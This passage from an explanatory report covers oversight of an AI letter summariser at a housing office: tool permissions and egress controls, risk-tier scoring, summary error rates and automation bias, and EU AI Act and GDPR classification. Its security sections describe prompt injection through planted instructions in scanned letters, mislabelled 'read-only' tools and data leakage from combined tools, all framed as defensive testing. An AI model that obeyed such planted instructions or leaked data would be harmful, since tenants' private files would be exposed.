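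A "read-only" label on a tool has a similar weakness. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool's supplier can attach a marker called *readOnlyHint*, which indicates that the tool does not modify its environment. The program that connects the model to the tool may then skip a confirmation request. But in a blog post for the Model Context Protocol (2026), its maintainers stress that the marker is only a hint. A dishonest supplier can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway. The specification therefore requires connecting programs to distrust these labels unless they trust the source. If a tool has no label, the programs are supposed to assume it can make destructive changes.

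Even a tool correctly labelled as read-only can leak data. A web-search tool, for example, may change nothing, but it sends the search terms to somebody else's server. The protocol has another marker for tools that deal with the outside world, but the maintainers note that no label on a single tool can describe the risk of combining it with others. They advise anyone who needs a guarantee against leaks to use network controls or sandboxing (running the software in a closed environment). Labels are still useful for deciding when to ask a user for confirmation, particularly if an organisation runs the tools itself.

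Enforcement starts with *separate credentials*, which means the summariser should have its own account in the tenancy database, with permission only to read the fields it needs. A shared or copied caseworker account would give it the caseworker's powers and make it hard to tell from the log which of them had done what. The office can also suspend a separate account without locking out any staff. The tool's account must not let staff get around the limits on their own access. AWS warns of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a person uses a more powerful system to do something they are not allowed to do themselves. If a caseworker cannot open the file of a neighbour who is also a tenant, the summariser should not be able to summarise it for her.

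*The receiving system must check permissions* for each request. If the model writes a command to end a tenancy, the database should reject it because the account lacks permission, however convincing the model's reason is. OpenAI advises organisations to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The Model Context Protocol likewise requires the servers that provide tools to implement access controls, which are a much stronger protection than a label.

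*Restricted outbound traffic* stops the summariser from leaking data to unapproved destinations. The office's network could let the summariser contact only the scan store, the tenancy database and the model provider. If the provider runs the model on its own computers, the letters and files still go there, so the office has to trust the provider with them.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting, is a working example of such restrictions. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, may prevent images from appearing in ordinary answers, and turns off the deep research and agent modes. OpenAI recommends it mainly for people who handle sensitive data. The company acknowledges that data could still leak through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features, and that an instruction planted in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer.

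*Plain-text output* removes the channels within the answer. The summariser's window should display the model's words as text, without loading images or making links clickable. Caseworkers will want a link to the original letter, which the office's own software can add beside the summary so that the address never comes from the model.

Staff should then test these controls. They can use the summariser's credentials, without involving the model, to try to change a dummy tenancy record and confirm that the database blocks the change. They can also scan a letter that contains a harmless planted instruction, such as one to load an image from a test server, and check whether any request leaves the network. A refusal from the model would not count as a pass, because it does not show whether the controls would have worked if the model had complied.

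A successful test applies only to the version tested. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination, and recommends blocking new capabilities until the person responsible has reviewed them. This is easy to arrange for the summariser if its account has a short list of permitted operations, because anything new stays blocked by default.

### From an inventory to a risk tier

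An office with dozens of AI tools may want to reduce each inventory to a single rating. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers one way to do this. Assessors score a system from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 12 dimensions and separately choose one of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. A system is high risk if any dimension scores 3 or its autonomy level is 5. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2, and low risk if every score is 1. An autonomy level of 3 or 4 can raise a borderline system from low to medium.

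The table applies the rubric to the three arrangements of the housing summariser. The scores are illustrative, and another assessor might defend different ones.

| Dimension | Screen only | Shared record | Shared record and reply agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Decision scope | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling (how far actions build on one another) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | 1 | 2 | 3 |
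| System reach | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blast radius (how many people an error can harm) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Persistence (memory) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Control over other agents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Aggregation (harm from combining data) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **15** | **25** | **31** |
| **Average** | **1.25** | **2.08** | **2.58** |
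| **Tier** | **High** | **High** | **High** |

All three arrangements rate as high risk, including the one that only puts a summary on a caseworker's screen. That one scores a 3 only for data sensitivity, because tenants' files contain personal data that privacy law protects, and the rubric gives regulated data the top score. If an assessor regarded the files as merely confidential, they would give a 2, and the summariser would drop to medium. Liu and colleagues similarly rate a typical "knowledge assistant", which finds and condenses information, as medium risk with a total of 14, but as high risk if it handles regulated data and remembers earlier sessions.

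They made the rule strict, so that no number of low scores can offset one high score, because they think an average would hide the danger. This is sensible for a system that can make irreversible payments, but at the housing office it puts a tool that shows a caseworker a summary in the same tier as a chain that can end tenancies. The recommended controls for the high tier include third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting, and the board may need to approve the system. Applying all of these to the screen-only summariser would be the kind of uniform governance that Gartner warns against.

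The framework also calculates an average score to help separate low from medium risk, but under the published rules the average never affects that distinction. A system can average 1.5 only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, and one such score already makes it medium risk.

The framework gives a multi-agent system the highest risk tier of any of its agents. A system that includes the reply agent is therefore rated high risk, because that agent is high risk by itself. But the rule would miss a danger that arises only from the combination. If one medium-risk agent reads untrusted letters and private files and another can send messages, the pair would be rated medium risk, even though together they have the full trifecta. Liu and colleagues list fuller coverage of multi-agent systems as future work.

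They report no empirical validation. They call their example scores illustrative and acknowledge that users may interpret the rubric differently. This matters for their "transaction agent", which can execute purchases and payments but gets a 1 for action authority, the score for read-only or advisory systems. By the rubric's own definitions, authority to execute full transactions should score 3. The agent is rated medium risk, while a decision-support system that only advises people is rated high risk because it uses regulated data.

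Nobody has yet shown that systems in the higher tiers cause more harm, or that two assessors would usually agree. The rubric is still a good list of things to ask about, and the housing office would learn more from the 12 scores than from the tier. Two people could score each system separately and discuss any dimension they scored differently. They should repeat this whenever the system gains a tool, a data source or a new reader of its output.

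## What oversight a summarisation tool still needs

Even if the housing office has tested the summariser and confirmed that it can only read and cannot leak data, a caseworker can act on a wrong summary. The controls the office still needs depend on what kinds of errors the summaries contain and how often readers notice them.

### Five kinds of error

Suppose the tenant who may have to leave in June also writes in her letter that her bedroom wall is damp and her neighbour blames the roof, that her heating failed on two nights last week, and that her son has asthma. The table shows five ways a summary could get her letter wrong.

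| Error | In the letter | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Nothing about rent | "Tenant wants a rent reduction" |
| Omission | Her son has asthma | Damp and heating only |
| Overgeneralisation | The heating failed on two nights | "Heating does not work" |
| Wrong attribution | Her neighbour blames the roof | "Tenant reports a leaking roof" |
| Lost uncertainty | She may have to leave in June | "Tenant is leaving in June" |

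Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. With the other four, a caseworker sees a statement that she can check against the letter if she doubts it. But if the summary leaves out the asthma, which may make the damp urgent, she can discover that only by reading the whole letter, and the summary was meant to save her that work.

Medical researchers have found that omissions are also common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 doctors wrote 147 comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, though one summary changed a patient's heart-valve disease from "moderate" to "severe". When the doctors reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than inventions, which researchers usually call hallucinations. They could comment only on the gaps they noticed, so they probably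 missed some. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a larger study of AI-written clinical notes, in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

### How often do summaries go wrong?

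British social work offers the closest parallel to the housing office. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a study of AI tools that record a conversation and turn it into official notes. The researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, and covered 17 authorities in England and Scotland. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the Institute's Imogen Parker (2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025.

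Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, describes the findings in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar on children's care. One social worker's tool added symptoms of suicidal ideation to a record, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversation. The charity CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) refers to such warnings in official records, but Bruff says the social worker removed this one before it reached the authority's system. Other interviewees described wrong names, and notes about pets or the weather that obscured a child's distress at home.

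Some social workers checked every line and saved no time. Others skimmed the text for two minutes and pasted it into the case system. None of them thought AI errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen possible errors in their colleagues' work, so they can't all have been right about their own checking.

The interviews cannot show how common these errors are, because nobody compared a random sample of records with the conversations behind them, and interviewees could describe only the errors they had noticed. Bruff says the frequency is hard to establish because councils mostly evaluate the tools by how much time they save. The false record proves that a tool can invent something serious, but this could happen in one case in a hundred or one in a million.

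The study also did not compare the tools with what people write unaided. Parker accepts that AI notes may be as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. A housing office that finds errors in its AI summaries should check how many its own staff make before blaming the tool.

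Studies that do give rates come from less similar work. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint project of the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, which include attributing claims to a publisher that never made them, were the most common, at 31% of answers. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72% of its answers, and each of the other three in less than 25%. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* adds that 20% of all answers contained invented or outdated details.

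These rates probably overstate the risk for the summariser, because it is given the letter, whereas the news assistants had to find their own sources. The rates also change quickly. ASIS International reports that, for questions specific to BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37% in the later one. But wrong attribution matters in letters too, since tenants often report what a neighbour, a doctor or another caseworker told them.

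Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured overgeneralisation by comparing the conclusions in 4,900 summaries from 10 models with those in the original scientific texts. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. When they asked ChatGPT-4o to summarise these abstracts, 65 of the 100 summaries contained one. When they also told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80.

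In general, the accuracy instruction made generalised conclusions more likely, with about 1.9 times the odds under the simple prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of full articles with summaries by human experts. They describe the AI summaries as nearly five times more likely to generalise, but this is an odds ratio of 4.85, so the difference in probability is smaller. Their test was also strict. A change of tense alone counted as generalising, and they did not judge whether the broader claim was true. The Claude models they tested stayed much closer to the originals, and all 10 models date from March 2025 or earlier. Still, an office should not treat "be accurate" in the prompt as a safeguard until it has tested the instruction on its own letters.

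More recent models still have some of these weaknesses. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The material ranged from Chinese fiction to EU law. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities without knowing who or what had written it. On average, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and for how much important information they contained. GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the humans for coherence. Smooth writing can make a summary look more reliable to a caseworker than it is.

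The same researchers show that the result depends on what counts as an error. Human writers often add background that is true but absent from the source. When the researchers checked summaries of science articles against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average, but their scores recovered when outside knowledge was also accepted. A housing office needs the stricter check against the source, because a summary that adds a true statement the tenant never made still misreports her letter.

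The comparison gives ratings rather than error rates, it includes no correspondence, and the leading developers have since released newer models. The housing office cannot learn from any published figure how often its own summariser will misread what a tenant has written.

### Do readers catch the errors?

A simulation with doctors suggests that many errors get through. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

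If those numbers apply to each error, the doctors caught 25% to 35% of them. The earlier housing office example used illustrative catch rates of 80% and 20%, and this result is much closer to the lower one. But the task was more like the drafter's than the summariser's, and a caseworker who has to write her own reply may think harder about the letter.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the second experiment, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The doctors, all trained in AI, diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. The newsletter AI-Rx reports a mean accuracy of 73.3% for this group and 84.9% for the group with error-free suggestions. It puts the reduction at 14 percentage points,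 although the two figures differ by 11.6.

AI-Rx attributes the loss to AI exposure, but both groups had access to AI. The trial therefore measures the harm from wrong advice and does not show that the doctors would have done better without AI. It also had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm, though harm occurred despite the training.

People can also rely on a summary that they say they distrust. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They generally ranked the reviews above the summaries, and sided with the reviews when the two conflicted. Yet the summaries were the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked them first. The researchers conclude that warnings meant to make people more sceptical may not help, since these participants already were. The results are also a reason to doubt surveys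 in which staff say they do not rely on the tool.

A trial in real clinics found no such influence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier did barely better than chance at telling which notes came from doctors who had a chatbot's assessment. Differences in diagnosis, test ordering, treatment plans and two other areas were also not significant. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's content. That seems too strong, because if the chatbot was usually right, a doctor who copied its assessment and one who reached her own would often write similar notes. Still, the result suggests that laboratory studies with planted errors may exaggerate the effect of AI on ordinary work.

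### What helps people check?

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports the most encouraging result, from a fact-checking experiment that used claims the AI was unsure about and varied how much of its work people could see. Showing people only the evidence the AI had found, alongside search results, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly. On claims it had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that was not significant. No other kind of help raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. The most persuasive displays helped most when the AI was right and did most harm when it was wrong, so they produced no overall gain.

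*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a later experiment, supports the same conclusion. It covers 122 difficult items, of which the AI got 76 wrong. People who saw the AI's top two answers did much better on the items the AI got right, but not meaningfully better on the rest. The researchers did not find this imbalance when people worked on smaller parts of a problem without seeing the AI's answers.

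Highlighting has a weaker record. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people from an online panel made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Highlighting passages in the text did not significantly change how often participants followed wrong suggestions (*p* = 0.48), while adding the AI's written reasoning made them follow wrong suggestions more often (*p* = 0.004). Tutors followed wrong suggestions less often than the panel did, but still often.

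*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) suggests that marking a possible error may not be enough, because the reader still has to compare the texts and work out the correction. The paper also cites an earlier finding that highlighted source text increased legal experts' trust and reduced their editing time. Neither effect is necessarily an improvement, because people who trust a wrong summary more will also edit it faster.

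A designer can also add prompts that make users stop and think, known as cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several in AI-assisted writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors. Users given prompts about the assumptions behind the AI's plan missed the fewest errors, and those given "what if" prompts missed the most. The difference was statistically significant but small (*V* = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). It would be premature to add either kind to the summariser without a local trial.

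For the housing office, these results favour a screen that shows the tenant's own words next to each statement in the summary, not a paragraph in which the model explains why its summary is right. However, none of the experiments tested caseworkers with letters. Links from the summary's statements to their source passages would also not lead a caseworker to facts the summary omits.

### The minimum controls

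Eight controls cover these failures at a modest cost.

| Control | How it works at the housing office | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped access | The summariser can open only the letter and that tenant's file | Another tenant's details in the summary, or in a leak |
| User login | Each caseworker signs in under her own name | Staff seeing files they may not open |
| Usage logs | The system stores the letter's number, the summary, the user and the model version | A known fault with no list of affected letters |
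| Tests on local documents | Staff try the tool on old letters before launch and after every update | All five kinds of error, if they recur |
| Links to source passages | Each statement opens the matching sentence in the letter | Invention, overgeneralisation, wrong attribution, lost uncertainty |
| Sampling after launch | A checker reads random letters and then their summaries | Omissions, and other errors that caseworkers miss |
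| Error-reporting route | One button sends the letter and summary to a named person | The same error, corrected by many caseworkers separately |
| User training | Caseworkers practise on summaries with known errors | Automation bias |

Gartner's list for read-only tools covers only the first four. This is a serious gap because the other four deal most directly with incorrect summaries.

No experiment shows that *scoped access*, *user login* or *usage logs* make summaries more accurate. The reasons to use them are ordinary security practice and the need to trace faults. Logs can also show whether people use a tool as its designers expect. In the 30-person study in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), participants rarely expanded the AI summaries, and the apparent benefits were not statistically significant. The housing office could log whether a caseworker opened the letter before she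 replied. This would identify letters she could not have read before replying, though opening a letter doesn't prove that she read it. The logs will contain tenants' personal details, so they need access limits and a deletion date.

*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* provides a method for *tests on local documents* that a small office could copy. The researchers gave seven AI note-taking products the same eight simulated consultations and checked each summary by hand against a human-verified transcript for omissions, hallucinations and factual inaccuracies. The office could use 100 old letters, including handwritten ones, letters with several requests and letters full of "if" and "might". A caseworker should list the points that matter in each letter before she sees the summary, because the summary may influence her view of what was important. Staff can also compare prompts on the same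 letters, which would reveal a problem like the one Peters and Chin-Yee found.

*Links to source passages* have the best experimental support of the eight, though the experiments were on fact-checking. The office's own software should create the links, for the security reasons given earlier. It can also flag any statement for which it finds no matching passage.

An *error-reporting route* draws on what the social workers already knew about errors in each other's records. It cannot measure how common errors are, because people report only what they notice and have time to report. Reports are most useful for finding patterns, such as a model treating every mention of a new job as a change of income after an update.

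The evidence for *user training* is mixed. The doctors in Pakistan had training and still followed bad advice, and participants in *First Impressions* did not lack scepticism. General lessons about AI are therefore unlikely to be enough. A practice session modelled on Biro and colleagues' experiment, with 18 summaries, four of them wrong, would show each caseworker which errors she missed and give the office a rough idea of what share of errors its caseworkers catch.

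Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland has a larger programme. Stephen Morgan, its social work director, told the CELCIS webinar that the council trained 1,100 staff in its transcription tool but left them free not to use it. About 300 now use it regularly, and staff must edit every note. Managers also check that records are personal to the family and do not look as though AI wrote them. The second check is questionable, because editing can remove the signs of AI and leave a false statement in place. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a body that works on legal rights in social care, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends almost the reverse, that AI-generated care records be clearly identifiable. A label would prompt the next caseworker to look at the source, but to check accuracy a manager has to compare the record with the conversation.

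### What 200 checks can show

*Sampling* is the only one of the eight controls that can estimate how often the live system is wrong. In this hypothetical example, the office picks 200 summaries at random over a month. A checker reads each letter and then its summary, and counts *material errors*, meaning those that could change what a caseworker does. At three minutes a letter, this takes 10 hours a month, whereas checking every summary would take 50 hours a day.

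She finds six material errors in the 200 letters, a rate of 3%. Another 200 letters would probably give a different rate, so the office needs a range. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, is 1.4% to 6.4%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. For 1,000 letters a day, the best estimate is 30 material errors, with a range of 14 to 64.

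If caseworkers caught errors at the same rate as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation, they would miss 20 to 23 of those 30 each day. Nobody knows whether caseworkers would do better, and the six errors in the sample are too few to show this, even if the office traces what happened to each letter.

The interval is wide enough to make monthly comparisons risky. A manager who sees six errors in May and nine in June has no good evidence that the tool has become worse. Even if a sample contained no errors, the true rate could quite possibly be about 1.5%, or 15 letters a day. Checking 2,000 summaries and finding 60 errors would narrow the range to between 23 and 38 letters a day, but the checking would take 100 hours.

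Checkers make mistakes too. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators looked for errors in short AI-written highlights of longer descriptions. Experts reviewed some of the passages the annotators had marked and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that the annotators marked facts they could not find quickly in a long source. A second person at the housing office should therefore confirm each of the six errors, which takes only a few minutes. Finding errors the first checker missed takes longer, because somebody has to reread some of the summaries judged correct.

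A random sample is also poor at finding rare errors, including the worst ones. In the earlier cost example, one letter in 1,000 led to a false notice to leave. A random sample of 200 has about an 82% chance of containing no such case. The office can improve its chances with a second sample of letters that contain words such as "leave", "move" or "notice". It should search the letters rather than the summaries, which may omit the subject. Suppose 50 letters a day contain these words, and one of the 50 becomes a false notice. A sample of 200 from this group would have less than a 2% chance of missing the problem. The office should report the two samples separately, because combining them would make the tool's overall error rate look worse than it is.

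## When the use of a system matters more than its autonomy

Source links and a monthly sample may be enough when a wrong summary only delays a repair, but they may not be enough when the same summariser condenses applications for social housing, where a mistake can keep a family from getting a home. The tool has the same permissions in both cases and a caseworker still starts it, so its rating on every scale of autonomy and agency stays the same. The European Union's AI Act nevertheless treats the two uses differently. In the rest of this section, the housing office is assumed to be a public body in an EU country that also decides who qualifies for social housing.

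### Purpose decides the category

Most of the Act's duties concern *high-risk* systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must check under EU safety law. The others have an intended purpose listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, essential public services, migration and justice, but only certain uses within each. The main duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a *deployer* and has fewer duties.

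The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission interprets the list. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have adopted the final version by early December.

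Under the draft, human involvement cannot take a system off the high-risk list, because a reviewer does not change what the system is for. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's claim for care benefits is high-risk, even though it changes nothing and the case handler makes the decision. Software that assigns court cases to judges by specialisation, workload and holidays is not high-risk, even though it makes the assignments itself.

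A system's intended purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them. For example, a provider could not advertise a summariser by demonstrating it on benefit claims and then rely on terms that forbid that use.

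### Four narrow exemptions

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system with a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions. It may perform a *narrow procedural task*, such as converting files or sorting documents into fixed categories. It may *improve finished human work*, for example by correcting the grammar of a decision without changing the result. It may *detect patterns in past decisions*, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, as long as it does not replace or influence the earlier judgement without proper human review. Or it may perform a *preparatory task* before an assessment, such as indexing or translation.

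The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Sorting documents by type can qualify, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" cannot, since that affects what the decision-maker considers. Human involvement can help show that a task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement, but a provider cannot obtain an exemption just by requiring someone to review the output.

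*Profiling* rules out all four exemptions. It means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability, finances or likely behaviour. Predicting which housing applicants will fall behind on rent would be profiling, but grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into parts that each fall outside it. In one of the draft's border-control examples, an AI system calculates how often travellers on different routes overstay, and an ordinary rules program applies those rates to named people and flags some for extra checks. The combination is high-risk, although neither part is on its own. This supports tracing the housing office's summaries through to their final effect, as the inventory does.

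The draft is less clear about agents. One passage treats linked agents as one system only if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Another, read literally, excludes every part of an agentic system from the exemptions. The first approach is more sensible, since under the second a tool that finds duplicate benefit claims would lose its exemption because an agent called it, even if the agent only filed the results.

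### How the draft treats summaries

The draft's examples suggest that a neutral summary can often escape the high-risk category. The table gives the closest examples in four areas.

| Area | Exempt or outside the category | High-risk, or likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | A summary of medical reports, if the case handler must review the relevant information in them | A recommendation on whether someone qualifies |
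| Asylum | A neutral summary of an interview | A summary that assesses credibility or links the applicant's statements to the law |
| Justice | Summaries of published judgments in a search database | A tool that identifies the relevant legal points in a case and summarises the text |
| Recruitment | A tool that organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Competence profiles that affect who reaches the shortlist |

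The benefits row also has an example close to the social workers' note-taking tools. A system that transcribes and summarises an interview with a benefit applicant is exempt if the case handler was present and can check the summary. The draft does not discuss what happens when a colleague who was not at the interview takes over the case.

These examples fit awkwardly with the general rule on preparatory tasks, which allows a tool to supply general information, such as a reference to the relevant law, but not a specific evaluation of the case. A summary of someone's medical reports lies between the two. It concerns one person, and the case handler bases the decision on it. The exemption therefore depends heavily on the handler also reviewing the reports, which is an optimistic assumption for a busy office, given the evidence that summaries sway even sceptical readers.

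In the asylum example, a summariser loses the exemption if it introduces elements that the applicant never mentioned, which language models occasionally do by mistake. The European Commission probably means only tools designed to add material, since classification depends on purpose, but it does not say so. A provider that wants the exemption should at least be able to show how often its tool invents facts.

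The court examples are hard to reconcile. A system that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence falls outside the category, while one that summarises or selects the key arguments from a hearing may fall inside it. But building a timeline also requires choosing which events matter. None of the recruitment examples involves summarising. A plain summary of a CV resembles the exempt database, but a line such as "limited management experience" begins to resemble a competence profile.

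### Three uses at the housing office

*Sorting letters by topic* is the easiest case. A tool that separates repair requests from rent queries does not evaluate anyone's eligibility for a public service, so it probably falls outside Annex III. If it also puts housing applications into fixed folders, it should still count as performing a narrow procedural task. Sorting applicants by urgency is different, because the draft's list of high-risk systems includes one that ranks applications for social housing. It is less clear whether a tool that ranks existing tenants' repairs would be high-risk, since those tenants have already qualified for their homes.

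*Summarising an application neutrally* falls within a listed use, because the summary helps a caseworker assess eligibility. It is probably exempt, by analogy with the medical reports, if the tool only condenses what the applicant wrote and the caseworker must read the relevant parts of the application. This is a judgement, because the draft has no example of a housing summary. A summary that goes beyond repeating that "the applicant reports depression" and adds that "the applicant may struggle to keep a tenancy" evaluates the person, which is probably profiling.

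A tool that summarises an application and gives a view on eligibility is almost certainly high-risk, because a line such as "income appears too high to qualify" is a specific evaluation of the case. This applies even if the tool is read-only and the caseworker may disagree.

The office could move from the second use to the third by adding one sentence to the summariser's standing instructions. The European Commission points out that a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The original supplier must then share technical information with the office, unless it has clearly specified that its system should not be made high-risk. Changes to the standing instructions therefore need the same review as a new permission.

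### Current dates and paperwork

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the EU AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for the uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

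A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes, so the housing office could not keep an old eligibility tool outside the rules indefinitely.

A provider that relies on an exemption must record its reasoning before it supplies the system. The record covers the system's intended purpose, which listed use applies, which exemption the provider relies on and why, and why the system does not profile people. Authorities can ask to see the record, require corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

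The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that lawmakers kept this duty for public accountability but reduced the information required. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows the older list, which included a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the countries where the system was available. The 2026 law deleted both entries. The provider must still state which exemption it relies on, but a tenant who consults the database will no longer see the grounds for it. The housing office should ask the supplier for the full assessment before it buys the summariser.

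### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law has a separate test that depends more on what people do with a system's output. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions, with safeguards, for certain contracts, decisions authorised by law, and explicit consent.

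The Court of Justice broadened this rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about them. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the lender would often be unable to explain the score and the agency that could explain it would have no duty under Article 22.

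A summary that describes an applicant as "probably ineligible" could have much the same effect as the score in SCHUFA. If caseworkers nearly always follow it, the office will find it hard to argue that people make the decisions. But it is uncertain whether the judgment extends this far, because it concerned a probability score that one organisation passed to another, whereas the housing office would both run the tool and make the decision. A court would probably examine whether the caseworker had really assessed the application. A neutral summary is less like the SCHUFA score, though an omission could still decide a case if nobody read the application.

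A summariser could therefore be exempt under the AI Act and still contribute to an automated decision under the GDPR. Its provider may have designed it to prepare cases neutrally, while the office lets its summaries determine the outcome. The office's usage logs would help show whether this is happening.

In February 2025, the Court added a right to a useful explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A person subject to an automated decision can learn which procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, and the company cannot meet this duty by supplying only a complex formula. The 2026 AI regulation did not amend Article 22, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate law that would reword the article and make automated decisions easier to justify where a contract is involved. An office relying on SCHUFA should therefore check what became of that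 proposal. The UK has already changed its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved in it.

### Clinical summaries as medical devices

Health regulators also look first at a system's purpose. In the UK, software can be a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. In guidance from April 2025, NHS England applied this to tools that listen to consultations and write notes. It considered that software is probably not a medical device if it only produces a transcript that a clinician can easily check, but probably is one if it uses generative AI to summarise the consultation.

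US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals, support a health professional rather than a patient, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that condenses written records and links each statement to its source has a reasonable chance of qualifying, but one that interprets a heart tracing does not. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026, so older examples may no longer apply.

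The same summariser, with the same autonomy, could thus be a device in Britain but not in the United States. Whether a clinician can check the output matters under both approaches, but under the British guidance summarising is itself a reason for more scrutiny. The consequences can be stricter under the EU's AI Act. A summariser that is a medical device and needs an outside assessment is high-risk by the product route, and the four exemptions do not apply.

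### What each approach misses

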